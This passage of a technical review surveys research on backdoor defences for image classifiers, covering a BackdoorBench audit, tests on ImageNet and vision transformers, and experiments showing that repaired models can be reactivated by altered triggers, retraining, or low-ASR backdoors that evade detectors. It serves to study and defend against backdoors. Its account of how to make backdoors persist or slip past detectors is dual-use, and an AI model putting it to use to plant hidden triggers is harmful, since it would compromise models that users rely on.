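| WaNet | never falls (original) | 91.50 | −1.84 |
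| WaNet | falls gradually | 94.18 | +0.78 |
| BadNets | falls gradually (original) | 93.71 | +0.50 |
| BadNets | never falls | 91.09 | −2.08 |

The sign followed the schedule in all 44 seeds, so the gain can be explained without the WaNet trigger or the removal of a backdoor. Xu and colleagues found the same reversal for BPP and for fine-tuning on VGG19-BN. They couldn't test Input-aware this way because the ASR of all five of its twins was too high.

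The reversal applies to the twins. On the WaNet trojan models, the three defences gained an average of 3.07 points with the original schedule. With the corrected schedule, they gained an average of 0.25 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Fine-tuning has a falling learning rate of its own, so it may partly be finishing the interrupted training. This can explain only part of the WaNet twin's gain, because about three quarters of that gain came before the rate began to fall.

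The learning-rate schedule also affects the residual ASR. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD removed BadNets in all 33 runs under the normal schedule, but in 15 of 33 when the learning rate never fell during the attack. Removal of WaNet also rose, from 21 of 24 runs to 33 of 33, once Xu and colleagues had corrected its schedule. A malicious trainer could perhaps use this to make a backdoor more persistent, but would lose about two points of clean accuracy.

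### The effect on ratings and published claims

The defence effectiveness rating treats any gain in clean accuracy as no change. Xu and colleagues calculated it for five defences from the accuracies on the leaderboard. The formula discarded a gain in 13 of the 15 results for WaNet, BPP and Input-aware, but in none of the 25 results for five attacks with a normal training schedule and a good starting accuracy. A defence thus appears to lose no accuracy on the three under-trained attacks, while the same defence may be rated lower for losing accuracy on the others.

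The effect on the rating is small. The formula halves every change, so counting the average gain of 3.07 points on WaNet would have added only 0.015 to the rating. Removing ten more points of attack success adds 0.05.

The accuracy gains have had more influence on researchers' claims. Xu and colleagues read 48 papers that cite BackdoorBench and propose a defence against installed backdoors. Two of these papers base a claim of no accuracy loss on the under-trained attacks. The TSBD paper reports that average clean accuracy rose from 91.34% to 91.70% after the defence, and the CGD paper reports a gain of 3.4% for WaNet.

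When Xu and colleagues reran both methods on WaNet's clean twins, which had no backdoor to remove, TSBD raised accuracy by 1.11 points and CGD raised it by 2.43. With the corrected schedule, TSBD lowered the twins' accuracy by 2.59 points and CGD lowered it by 0.41. Only one person classified the 48 papers, so the count of two is less certain than these experimental results.

### What the audit leaves open

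The audit doesn't change which defence is best against a given attack. All the defences start from the same trojan model, so a low starting accuracy shifts all their reported accuracy losses by the same amount. When Xu and colleagues recalculated the ratings with a normally trained twin as the starting point, none of the 28 pairs of defences changed order under any attack. Retraining WaNet with the corrected schedule reversed 3 of the 28 pairs, but none of these differences was clear across seeds. The low starting accuracy does affect comparisons between attacks, averages over several attacks, and claims that a defence improves the model.

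More worryingly, fine-tuning and NAD left far more attack success in Xu and colleagues' own set-up than in BackdoorBench. They trained BadNets models with their own code, using an ordinary ResNet-18 and a poisoning rate of 5%, and fine-tuned them with BackdoorBench's settings. The residual ASR was 37%, compared with 1.5% in BackdoorBench's software. Fine-tuning reached the 5% limit in 1 of 8 runs, compared with all 11 in BackdoorBench. NAD left 48% in their set-up and 1.4% in BackdoorBench.

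Fine-tuning left about 25 times as much attack success in one set-up as in the other, against the attack that most defences remove easily. Xu and colleagues don't isolate the cause. The two set-ups differ in the network and the poisoning rate, among other things, and Wu and colleagues had found that fine-tuning can work less well at moderate poisoning rates than at 10%.

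## Larger datasets, other architectures and imperfect clean data

Most of the results so far come from small images and convolutional networks, and most of the sanitisation methods had clean images from the trojan model's training set. A defender may instead have a model with a thousand classes or a vision transformer, or may have only photographs from the web to use as clean data. Abad and colleagues tested published defences on larger datasets and several kinds of network, and Wei, Yang and colleagues replaced the usual clean images with less suitable ones.

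### What researchers usually test

Abad and colleagues' systematisation covers 183 papers, 181 of them from nine leading AI and security conferences. They added the other two, which introduced STRIP and fine-pruning, because researchers often compare new defences with these two methods. A typical paper tests its defence on about three datasets and against one to five attacks, usually with a ResNet-family network. BadNets and Blended are the most common attacks, and the five most common all date from 2021 or earlier.

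Abad and colleagues conclude that 73% of the defences use only CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that most papers use three datasets. The 73% is more plausibly the share of papers that use at least one of the two.

About 58% of the papers consider an adaptive attacker (55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences). Only about 5% report how long the defence takes to run.

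Fewer than half of the papers report clean accuracy, 48% at AI conferences and 39% at security conferences. Some of these papers propose detectors, which leave the model unchanged. But the omission is serious for a sanitisation method, because it can also achieve a low residual ASR by ruining the model.

### Published defences at their default settings

Abad and colleagues then ran over 3,000 experiments of their own. They used MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The networks were ResNet-18, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet, Narcissus and AdvDoor, which uses the same adversarial perturbation as the trigger for every image. Poisoning rates were 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, with 0% as a control.

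The paper counts 16 defences in one place and 15 in another, and its table lists 16. Most act before or during training, or look for signs of a backdoor. None is an input transformation. Neural attention distillation (NAD) and I-BAU are the two familiar methods that repair a finished model without first detecting a backdoor.

Every defence used the default settings from its official code. The table shows average residual ASR in per cent, with clean accuracy in brackets. It also includes Metasift, which tries to select a clean subset of possibly poisoned training data.

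| Poisoning rate | NAD, CIFAR-100 | I-BAU, CIFAR-100 | Metasift, CIFAR-100 | NAD, ImageNet-1K | I-BAU, ImageNet-1K | Metasift, ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6 (68.3) | 0.6 (39.6) | 0.4 (12.6) | 50.0 (0.1) | 0.1 (1.2) | 0.1 (70.9) |
| 0.5% | 32.0 (65.1) | 24.6 (39.4) | 8.3 (12.6) | 42.9 (0.1) | 0.1 (2.1) | 0.1 (71.0) |
| 1% | 33.2 (64.5) | 24.6 (40.2) | 22.7 (12.3) | 50.0 (0.1) | 0.9 (2.1) | 0.2 (70.8) |
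| 5% | 20.5 (61.8) | 25.9 (38.6) | 47.5 (12.2) | 50.0 (0.1) | 4.4 (1.7) | 0.5 (71.1) |
| 20% | 25.0 (62.1) | 26.2 (38.2) | 68.3 (9.1) | 50.0 (0.1) | 0.3 (1.0) | 1.4 (70.8) |

These residual ASRs look better than they are, because several of the attacks were weak even without a defence. On CIFAR-100, the undefended ASR was only 34–48% for WaNet, and 37–51% for Blended on the three convolutional networks. The undefended ASR averaged about 74% over all attacks and networks, so NAD removed roughly 40 to 55 points.

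NAD's averages at poisoning rates of 1% and 5% cover different attacks, so they don't show whether NAD works better at 5%, as it seems to. The rows for 5% and 20% omit Narcissus because, as a clean-label attack, it can't poison more than 1% of CIFAR-100. NAD reduced the ASR of the easier triggers to 1% or less, but other attacks kept much of their success, and the average obscures this difference.

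The 0% row shows how the defences affect a model with no backdoor, much like the clean twins in Xu and colleagues' audit of BackdoorBench. Undefended clean models averaged 79.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100. NAD lowered this by about 12 points and I-BAU by about 40. In the audit, which used CIFAR-10, NAD lowered accuracy by 0.33 points and I-BAU by 5.70.

NAD and PDB, which acts during training, kept clean accuracy on MNIST between 92% and 99% but left an ASR of about 10–18%. This remaining ASR doesn't appear to be the 10% floor seen in TrojanZoo, because Narcissus, which failed on MNIST, had an ASR of only 0.07–0.17% on undefended models. That ASR would have been much higher if the test had included target-class images, which the models almost always classify correctly.

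### Collapse on ImageNet-1K

NAD reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet-1K to 0.1%, the score a model would get by predicting the same class for every image. The ASR figures suggest that the models did this. Such a model has an ASR of 100% if it always predicts the target class and 0% otherwise. An average ASR of 50.0% would therefore mean that half of the models always predicted the target class, and 42.9% would mean that three in seven did.

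The 50.0% also appears at a poisoning rate of zero, so we can't infer anything about a backdoor from it. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would rarely produce the target. A numerical failure that makes the software return a default class might explain why the target came up so often.

I-BAU's models had an ASR below 5% at every poisoning rate but classified at most 2.1% of clean images correctly, so they were hardly more useful.

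Abad and colleagues acknowledge that the default settings probably made several defences look worse, but argue that tuning would have been less fair and less realistic. Their argument is strong for attack success, which a defender can't measure without knowing the trigger, but weaker for clean accuracy. Anyone with a few labelled photographs would notice a repaired model with a 99.9% error rate and try again with a lower learning rate.

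The collapse therefore shows that the default settings of NAD and I-BAU don't work on ImageNet-1K, though the methods could still work there with other settings. Gentler settings would preserve more accuracy but might leave the backdoor in place. In BackdoorBench's tests, NAD reduced the ASR of the Blended attack only when the distillation was strong.

Metasift was the only defence to combine a low ASR with high accuracy on ImageNet-1K. However, it filters the training data, so it cannot help someone who has downloaded a trained model. It also did badly on the smaller CIFAR-100, where its clean accuracy was about 12% and its ASR rose to 68.3%. Perhaps the subset it selected there was too small to train a good classifier.

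Larger datasets also cause practical problems. Some runs on ImageNet-1K needed more than 300 GB of memory, and others reached a time limit of 10 or 24 hours. Excluding Neural Cleanse and UNICORN, the 2,798 runs that finished took over 170 days of computing time.

### Vision transformers

Many defences rely on the structure of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the image. A vision transformer relates each patch of the image to all the others. Abad and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-100, many defences did worst on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. On MNIST, several defences preserved the accuracy of all the convolutional networks but greatly reduced the transformer's.

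NAD is probably an example. It kept clean accuracy between about 65% and 75% on the convolutional networks, but averaged about 63% over all four networks. If the networks count equally in that average, ViT-B/16 must have scored between 30% and 60%, compared with 91% without a defence.

By contrast, Trap and Replace, which acts during training, preserved much of the transformer's accuracy but left an ASR of about 51%, compared with 7% on DenseNet-121.

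How attackers plant backdoors in transformers may also matter. According to *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), they commonly fine-tune a clean pre-trained model on poisoned data. The model learns its ordinary task before the backdoor, so the two are separate from the start. Abad and colleagues' transformer was often the hardest network to repair without damage, although one might expect this separation to make a backdoor easier to remove. Their transformer had probably also been pre-trained, since it was at least 12 points more accurate on CIFAR-100 than any of the convolutional networks.

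### Narcissus on CIFAR-100

Narcissus was the only clean-label attack in the experiment. Without a defence, its ASR on CIFAR-100 ranged from 47% on ViT-B/16 to 84% on ResNet-18. Metasift and AIBD reduced it the most, but they also reduced clean accuracy to below 10%. Trap and Replace was a better compromise, with about 22% ASR and 53% clean accuracy, but it requires the defender to control the training.

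These results support the suspicion that Narcissus is hard to remove because its trigger resembles real features of the target class, but they come from a single dataset. On ImageNet-1K, each class is only about 0.1% of the training data, and Narcissus had an ASR below 2% before any defence, even with a whole class poisoned. A low ASR for Narcissus after a defence on ImageNet-1K would therefore not show that the defence works.

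### Repeated runs and the consistency score

Abad and colleagues repeated one test ten times for each defence, using BadNets on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18 and a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Clean accuracy was stable for most of the methods, but the residual ASR fluctuated widely for more than half of them. A single run can therefore be misleading about whether a defence works, even if it gives a fair idea of how much clean accuracy is lost. The defender also can't repeat the repair and keep the best result, because they can't measure the ASR.

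To measure how much a defence's ASR depends on the dataset, they introduced the mean absolute difference score, or MADS:

$$\text{MADS}=\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\Bigg(\frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\big|a_{ej}-\bar a_e\big|\Bigg)$$

Here $a_{ej}$ is the defence's residual ASR in experiment $e$ on dataset $j$, and $\bar a_e$ is its average over the $D$ datasets. The MADS averages the absolute differences between the two over all datasets and all $E$ experiments, so a lower score means more consistent results. If a defence leaves an ASR of 1% on MNIST, 1% on CIFAR-100 and 40% on ImageNet-1K, the average is 14%, the three results differ from it by 13, 13 and 26 points, and the MADS is 17.3.

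Consistent results are not necessarily good. A defence that left an ASR of 95% on every dataset would have a perfect MADS of zero, and so would one that made every model predict the same non-target class for every input.

Something close to this happened in the experiment. Only I-BAU, Trap and Replace and PDB had scores near zero. I-BAU destroyed the ImageNet-1K models, and Trap and Replace left them with a clean accuracy of about 14%. PDB didn't produce usable results on ImageNet-1K, so its score was presumably based on only the two easier datasets.

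MADS also includes differences unrelated to the defence. The undefended ASR of Blended on ResNet-18 was 100% on MNIST, 51.2% on CIFAR-100 and 84.7% on ImageNet-1K. A defence that did nothing would therefore score 18.3, slightly worse than the invented defence that failed only on ImageNet-1K. Measuring how far the ASR falls relative to its starting value would avoid some of this problem but would still ignore clean accuracy.

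### Clean data from another source

Companies that download a model seldom have clean images from its training set. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, point out that many sanitisation experiments assume that such images are available, including those on ANP, NAD, FT-SAM and BackdoorBench. They used BackdoorBench's software to test sanitisation without them.

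On CIFAR-10, they trained trojan models on 95% of the training set at a poisoning rate of 10%. They then gave each defence the same number of clean images, 5% of the original training set, from one of several sources:

- images the model had already seen in training, chosen with perfect knowledge of which ones were clean
- the remaining 5% of the training set, which the model hadn't seen ("reserved")
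- unseen images with altered brightness
- synthetic images from a generative model
- photographs of the same kinds of object from ImageNet, reduced to CIFAR-10's size ("external").

Images the model had already seen preserved clean accuracy best but were less effective at removing some backdoors, for example when the defender fine-tuned a model backdoored by the Blended attack. This fits Zhu and colleagues' explanation that a model makes few errors on familiar images, so fine-tuning hardly changes its weights. Unfamiliar images cause more errors and change the weights more, which disrupts both the backdoor and the model's useful knowledge.

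The table gives the results for BadNets on PreAct-ResNet18, with clean accuracy first and residual ASR second, both in per cent. FST is another fine-tuning method. The last column adds Guided Input Calibration (GIC), the remedy that Wei and colleagues propose.

| Defence | Reserved images | Synthetic images | External images | External images with GIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Polarizer | 87.9 / 0.2 | 87.3 / 1.0 | 84.3 / 0.1 | 86.1 / 0.1 |
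| ANP | 89.0 / 1.3 | 88.4 / 0.5 | 82.7 / 0.0 | 86.5 / 0.0 |
| SAU | 86.8 / 0.7 | 88.5 / 0.4 | 79.9 / 0.8 | 84.0 / 1.2 |
| FST | 86.5 / 0.2 | 85.0 / 0.3 | 77.6 / 0.3 | 84.4 / 1.0 |
| FT-SAM | 90.2 / 1.2 | 87.8 / 0.8 | 79.7 / 0.8 | 87.0 / 1.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 88.7 / 1.9 | 86.2 / 3.2 | 76.4 / 1.7 | 85.1 / 1.1 |

BadNets is easy to remove with any of these images, so the image source mainly affects clean accuracy. Using external instead of reserved images lowers clean accuracy by 12.3 points for plain fine-tuning and 10.5 for FT-SAM. ANP and Neural Polarizer lose only 6.3 and 3.5 points, probably because they change less of the model. FT-SAM has the highest clean accuracy of the six defences with reserved images but falls to fourth with external ones.

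Synthetic images did much less damage on CIFAR-10 than on Tiny ImageNet, and SAU was more accurate on CIFAR-10 with synthetic images than with reserved ones. On Tiny ImageNet, FT-SAM with synthetic images reduced clean accuracy to 15.4% for BadNets, 18.6% for Blended and 22.0% for Input-aware. The same network scores about 58% on Tiny ImageNet in BackdoorBench after ordinary training. The ASR was below 2% in all three cases, so these repairs would have looked successful if judged by ASR alone.

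### Guided Input Calibration

GIC slightly alters the available images so that the trojan model finds them more familiar. For each image, the defender looks for a small change that makes the model more confident in the correct label:

$$\min_{g:\ \|g(x_i)-x_i\|_p\le\delta}\ \sum_{(x_i,y_i)}\ell\big(f(g(x_i)),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a clean image with label $y_i$, $g(x_i)$ is its altered version, $f$ is the trojan model, and $\delta$ limits the size of the change. The method works like an adversarial attack in reverse, altering the image to move the model's prediction towards the correct label. In the experiments, Wei and colleagues let each pixel value change by up to 0.1 and searched for 100 steps. The defender then uses the altered images to sanitise the model with an ordinary method.

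With external images, GIC increased clean accuracy for all six defences in the table, by between 1.7 and 8.6 points. FT-SAM's results for six attacks on CIFAR-10 show a similar gain:

| Attack | Clean accuracy without GIC | With GIC | ASR without GIC | With GIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 79.7 | 87.0 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Blended | 80.5 | 88.7 | 10.1 | 10.5 |
| Input-aware | 85.1 | 90.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
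| SIG | 80.9 | 85.1 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| LF | 82.4 | 89.8 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| WaNet | 83.6 | 89.7 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

On average, clean accuracy rose by 6.5 points and the ASR by 0.3. GIC recovered much of the accuracy lost by using external images, but Blended's ASR stayed at about 10%. On Tiny ImageNet with synthetic images, GIC raised clean accuracy from 15–22% to 40–45%, still well below an ordinarily trained model's.

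Using a trojan model to adjust its own clean data risks reinforcing the backdoor. Suppose the target class is "aeroplane". The quickest way to make the model more confident about a photograph of an aeroplane may be to add something like the trigger. Training on the altered photograph with the label "aeroplane" would then strengthen the association between the trigger and that class.

The limit of 0.1 rules out an opaque white patch on most backgrounds, but a faint overlay might partly fit within it. Wei and colleagues report that the altered images don't look like poisoned ones, and the small changes in ASR suggest that any reinforcement was slight. Their own explanation for the increases is that more familiar images move the weights less.

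Their theorem doesn't remove the concern. It covers a model with two classes and a linear final layer:

$$\|\phi(g(x))-\phi(x')\|^2\ \le\ 4M^2-\frac{4}{\|W\|^2}\Big(\log\frac{1-p}{p}\Big)^2$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the vector of the model's internal features for an image $x$, $M$ is the greatest length such a vector can have, and $W$ contains the final layer's weights. The training image $x'$ is one for which the model has the same confidence $p$ as for the altered image $g(x)$. The upper limit on the distance between the features of $x'$ and $g(x)$ shrinks as $p$ approaches 1.

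The inequality is correct, but $x'$ can be any training image with the right confidence. The training set includes the attacker's poisoned images, and a trojan model is usually very confident about those too. The theorem therefore allows GIC to move a target-class photograph towards the poisoned images as readily as towards clean ones.

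## Whether low attack success means the backdoor is gone

Researchers measure residual ASR by showing the repaired model the attacker's original trigger. But an attacker can alter a trigger that stops working, and the model's owner may train the model further after the repair. In two studies from 2024, such changes often raised the ASR of repaired models from below 5% to above 90%.

A rise like this is evidence that the backdoor survived only if it is larger than the rise in a never-poisoned model under the same test. A small, well-chosen change to an image can fool a model that never had a backdoor, and any model can learn a new trigger from enough examples.

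### The backdoor existence coefficient

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, looked for traces of the backdoor inside repaired models. Zhu and Wu had also helped to develop FT-SAM, one of the methods they tested. Their backdoor existence coefficient (BEC) compares the repaired model with the trojan model from before the repair and with a clean model. The calculation has three steps:

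1. In each layer of the trojan model, find the neurons whose output changes most when the trigger appears.
2. Run triggered images through all three models and record the outputs of these neurons. Then measure how similar the repaired model's outputs are to the trojan model's, and do the same for the clean model. The similarity score, centred kernel alignment, is 1 if two models arrange the images in the same pattern and near 0 if the patterns are unrelated.
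3. Rescale the similarity in each layer so that the trojan model scores 1 and the clean model 0, and average over the layers.

$$\rho_{\text{BEC}}=\frac1N\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(l)}_{D,A}-S^{(l)}_{C,A}}{S^{(l)}_{A,A}-S^{(l)}_{C,A}}$$

$S^{(l)}$ is the similarity between two models in layer $l$, and $N$ is the number of layers. $A$ is the trojan model, $D$ the repaired (defended) one and $C$ the clean one. $S_{A,A}$ is 1 because it compares a model with itself. For example, if the repaired model's similarity to the trojan model is 0.8 in some layer and the clean model's is 0.5, that layer's score is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

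Zhu and colleagues found that the BEC often stayed high even when the ASR was close to zero. It was highest for FST, which resets the model's final layers before fine-tuning, and relatively low for SAU, FT-SAM and I-BAU. They suggest that these three do better because their objectives resemble adversarial training, while resetting the final layers mainly interrupts the backdoor's path to the output.

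The scale probably exaggerates how much of the backdoor remains. A repaired model inherits its weights from the trojan model, so its neurons still resemble the trojan model's for reasons unrelated to the trigger. If the clean model was trained separately, its neurons may do quite different jobs from the trojan model's neurons in the same positions. A useful control would be a model that started as a trojan model and provably lost its backdoor. The formula can also give a negative score, although Zhu and colleagues state a range from 0 to 1.

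A defender can't calculate the BEC in practice, because it requires the real trigger and a clean version of the model.

### Altering the trigger

Zhu and colleagues also measured how often a slightly altered trigger works on a repaired model. They searched for a single small change that, added to every triggered image, would make the model classify as many of them as possible as the target class. The change could alter each pixel value by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one version of the test they used the model's weights, and in the other they used only its confidence scores.

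The table gives average ASRs in per cent for seven attacks on CIFAR-10, with a PreAct-ResNet18 network and a poisoning rate of 10%. The last row shows the results of the same test on clean models.

| Model | Original trigger | Altered trigger, weights known | Altered trigger, scores only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.2 | 97.6 | 71.6 |
| NAD | 29.0 | 97.2 | 54.0 |
| I-BAU | 6.8 | 84.8 | 60.3 |
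| FT-SAM | 4.4 | 96.0 | 75.1 |
| FST | 2.4 | 96.5 | 55.3 |
| SAU | 2.1 | 91.5 | 43.2 |
| Never poisoned | – | 85.0 | 57.0 |

Altering the trigger with knowledge of the model's weights raised the ASR of repaired models by 76.9 points on average. The same attack reached 85.0% on clean models and 93.9% on repaired ones, so most of this rise is not evidence of a backdoor. The repaired models include those treated with Neural Cleanse and NAD, which had left many of the original triggers working. Without those two methods, the difference between repaired and clean models falls from 8.9 to 7.2 points.

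I-BAU's average is no higher than the clean models' only because of one attack, Input-aware, whose altered trigger succeeded on 21.8% of images. The other six attacks averaged 95.3%. When the search used only confidence scores, attack success for SAU and FST was below that of the clean models. For FT-SAM it was 18 points above the clean models, the clearest sign of a surviving backdoor among the four methods that had stopped most of the original triggers.

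A low result in the scores-only test may simply mean that the search went badly. On models repaired with NAD, for instance, the LF attack had an ASR of 75.5% with its original trigger but 17.0% with the altered one.

CIFAR-10 is a poor place to look for a difference, because clean models are so easy to fool there. In the other three set-ups, again with the weights known, the gap is wider:

| Set-up | Never poisoned | Repaired | Difference (points) |
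|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.8 | 71.0 | 31.3 |
| VGG19-BN, CIFAR-10 | 68.8 | 85.2 | 16.4 |
| PreAct-ResNet18, GTSRB | 53.3 | 67.1 | 13.8 |

These differences are better evidence that something of the backdoor remains, although the averages may again include repairs that failed on the original trigger.

Zhu and colleagues report that, for most attacks, a repaired model's BEC correlates strongly with its ASR under the altered trigger. But each correlation is based on only six defences, and FT-SAM doesn't fit the pattern well, because its BEC is relatively low but its ASR is 96.0%.

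Changes worked out on models repaired with other methods still gave an average ASR of 80.6% on SAU and 70.3% on FST, but this test had no clean model for comparison. The published figures for FT-SAM in this test are identical to I-BAU's figures from the test where the weights were known, which looks like a copying error.

The clean control is also missing for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. After repair with CleanCLIP, the average ASR of four attacks was 26.8% with the original triggers and 80.5% with altered ones. Some of that increase would presumably occur on a clean CLIP model too.

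A defender could respond by adding random noise to every incoming image. With the strongest noise tested, the altered trigger still had an ASR of 57% to 75% on models repaired with FST, FT-SAM, I-BAU or SAU, while clean accuracy fell to between 67% and 70%.

Dunnett and colleagues later included this re-activation test in their evaluation of invertible pruning masks. The test can help distinguish methods with similar residual ASRs, such as their masks, FT-SAM and SAU.

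### Training the repaired model again

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, measured how quickly a repaired model relearns its old trigger. They trained each model for five epochs on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, one to ten of which carried the trigger and the target label. If the repair had removed the backdoor, the model should learn the trigger no faster than a clean one.

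One control was a model that had never been poisoned. The other was a trojan model after "exact purification", which means fine-tuning it on correctly labelled images containing the real trigger, rather than the reconstructed one that a defender would have to use.

Each cell below gives the ASR in per cent before and after this extra training, for ResNet-18 models with an original poisoning rate of 5%. Min and colleagues propose the remedy in the last row.

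| Model | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | Label-consistent | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.6 / 0.2 | 0.9 / 8.1 | 0.6 / 1.3 | 0.8 / 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Exact purification | 0.9 / 1.1 | 3.4 / 4.9 | 0.5 / 2.5 | 0.5 / 0.4 | 2.2 |
| ANP | 4.2 / 100.0 | 0.3 / 54.9 | 0.4 / 82.7 | 0.9 / 97.9 | 83.9 |
| FT-SAM | 2.1 / 100.0 | 2.0 / 78.9 | 4.8 / 72.2 | 3.1 / 97.9 | 87.3 |
| BTI-DBF | 1.1 / 100.0 | 0.0 / 99.8 | 2.5 / 68.6 | 2.6 / 100.0 | 92.1 |
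| FST | 0.8 / 100.0 | 0.8 / 99.9 | 0.6 / 85.5 | 0.4 / 90.4 | 93.9 |
| I-BAU | 1.6 / 100.0 | 5.8 / 100.0 | 1.6 / 94.0 | 2.5 / 99.3 | 98.3 |
| Path-Aware Minimization | 1.1 / 3.9 | 1.7 / 2.7 | 1.2 / 3.3 | 4.9 / 8.3 | 4.6 |

This is much stronger evidence than the altered triggers gave. The five existing methods end more than 80 points above the never-poisoned model. Exact purification also started from the trojan model, so inheriting that model's weights does not by itself explain why the backdoor returns quickly.

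Exact purification makes the backdoor much harder to bring back, but this doesn't prove that a backdoor can be erased. Purification may instead have taught the model to ignore this particular trigger, which could also slow relearning.

The difference is in how fast the models learn the trigger, since a clean model would also learn it eventually. Min and colleagues used so few triggered images partly because even ten BadNets images would have raised the clean model's ASR considerably.

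The backdoor doesn't always return so fully. With I-BAU on ResNet-50, ASR rose only to 17.9% for BadNets and 23.7% for the label-consistent attack, compared with 4.1% and 4.4% on the clean model. When the original poisoning rate was 1%, Blended's ASR after ANP and extra training was 0.8%, below the clean model's 2.8%.

An attacker usually can't retrain somebody else's model, but an owner who repairs a downloaded model may then fine-tune it on pictures from the web. In this experiment, a few triggered pictures among a thousand were enough to restore the backdoor.

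Min and colleagues therefore tested whether a small network could disturb each image in a way that had the same effect as the retraining. These disturbances raised the ASR of triggered images on repaired models by 66.1 points on average, with little effect on untriggered images or on clean models. Disturbances tuned for one repair method gave an average ASR of 32.1% on models repaired with other methods.

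The low ASR on clean models is less informative than it looks, because Min and colleagues partly selected the disturbances for this result. In a first version of the test, the disturbances also fooled clean models. They then added a penalty for fooling the exactly purified model, which stood in for a clean one. The small network also receives the triggered image as input and may itself have learned to recognise the trigger. A fairer control would train the same kind of network directly against a clean model.

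### Why the backdoor comes back

Min and colleagues explain the fast return by how close the repaired model remains to the trojan one. They mixed the weights of the two models in different proportions and measured the ASR of each mixture:

$$W_t=(1-t)\,W_0+t\,W_1,\qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

$W_0$ contains the trojan model's weights and $W_1$ the repaired model's. The mixture goes from the trojan model at $t=0$ to the repaired model at $t=1$.

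With the ordinary repair methods, the ASR rose above 20% in mixtures that gave the trojan model more than half the weight. With exact purification, it stayed at 2% or less until the trojan model's share exceeded about 80%. Ordinary methods apparently stop as soon as the original trigger fails, when a little further training can still restore the backdoor.

This explanation fits the results but is incomplete. Retraining doesn't have to follow the straight line between the two models, and a low ASR along that line doesn't guarantee a low ASR in other directions.

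### Moving further from the trojan model

The remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), is a form of fine-tuning meant to move the model further along this line. The defender uses clean images and copies with a trigger that BTI-DBF has reconstructed, all with their correct labels, and minimises

$$\min_W\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\left[\ell\left(f\Big(W+\rho\,\frac{W_0-W}{\|W_0-W\|_2};\,x\Big),\,y\right)\right]$$

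$W$ denotes the current weights, $W_0$ the original trojan weights, and $\rho$ the size of a step from $W$ towards $W_0$. For each batch, the defender takes this step and then, as in FT-SAM, uses the gradient at the shifted weights to update the unshifted ones. The shifted model is closer to the trojan model and reacts more strongly to the trigger, so training has more to correct.

FT-SAM shifts the model in the direction that raises the loss most, whereas PAM shifts it toward the trojan model. FT-SAM worked much less well than PAM even when it used BTI-DBF's reconstructed triggers, and its ASRs were 92% to 100% after the extra training. The direction of PAM's shift therefore seems to matter, not just the additional data.

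On ResNet-18, PAM left an average ASR of 2.2% before the extra training and 4.6% after it, and lowered clean accuracy from 94.6% to 92.7%. On CIFAR-100, the ASR after the extra training was 1.0%. PAM did worse on Tiny ImageNet, where clean accuracy fell from 73.1% to 68.2% and the ASR rose from 1.6% to 7.5%, with 14.3% for SSBA. The 7.5% is still far below FT-SAM's average of 87.3% on the same dataset, but above the clean model's 1.4%.

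A larger $\rho$ gives more protection but lowers clean accuracy. Against Blended on CIFAR-10, when $\rho$ increased from 0.1 to 0.9, the ASR after the extra training fell from 33.3% to 0.3%, and the repaired model's clean accuracy fell from 94.0% to 92.0%.

In the main CIFAR-10 tests, Min and colleagues set $\rho$ to 0.5 for Blended and SSBA and to 0.9 for the other two attacks. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't choose $\rho$ this way. They suggest choosing a value that keeps clean accuracy, which a defender can measure, above a fixed level such as 92%. They tested PAM against retraining, the threat it was designed to resist, but not against altered triggers.

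### Backdoors with a deliberately low ASR

An attacker might also choose a low attack success rate from the start. Riaz and Yu (2026), in *Low-ASR Backdoors*, point out that detectors are usually tested on backdoors that work nearly every time. They made trojan models partly unlearn their triggers, which left some attack success and hardly changed clean accuracy.

Exact purification uses much the same kind of training but doesn't stop early, and Min and colleagues found that further training then restored little of the backdoor. How much of the backdoor survives may therefore depend on when the unlearning stops.

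Four detectors, Neural Cleanse, STRIP, FreeEagle and DeBackdoor, recognised the ordinary trojan models but classified their low-ASR versions as clean. FreeEagle looks for a class that attracts unusually strong responses inside the model. On CIFAR-10, its anomaly score fell from 2.51 for the ordinary trojan model to 0.22 for the low-ASR version, below the alarm threshold of 1. DeBackdoor searches for a trigger that works as often as possible and scores its success from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, the triggers it found scored 0.91 on the ordinary trojan model, 0.16 on the low-ASR version and 0.11 on a clean model.

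One of the reported misses is doubtful. For a low-ASR WaNet model on GTSRB, DeBackdoor found scores of up to 0.95 for classes other than the target. It had flagged another trojan model at 0.92, so a defender using it would probably have suspected the WaNet model too, even if for the wrong class.

Riaz and Yu tested whether the weakened backdoors were still useful by counting how many small adjustments an image needed before the model assigned it to the target class. Triggered images on which the low-ASR backdoor had failed needed about two adjustments, compared with about 30 for ordinary images on a clean model.

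This comparison changes both the model and the image. The trigger might bring an image closer to the target class even on a clean model, and Riaz and Yu could have checked this by adjusting triggered images on that model. The unlearning might also have made the low-ASR model easier to fool in general, which a test with untriggered images would reveal. The gap between two and 30 is large enough to suggest that some of the backdoor remains, but it doesn't show how much.

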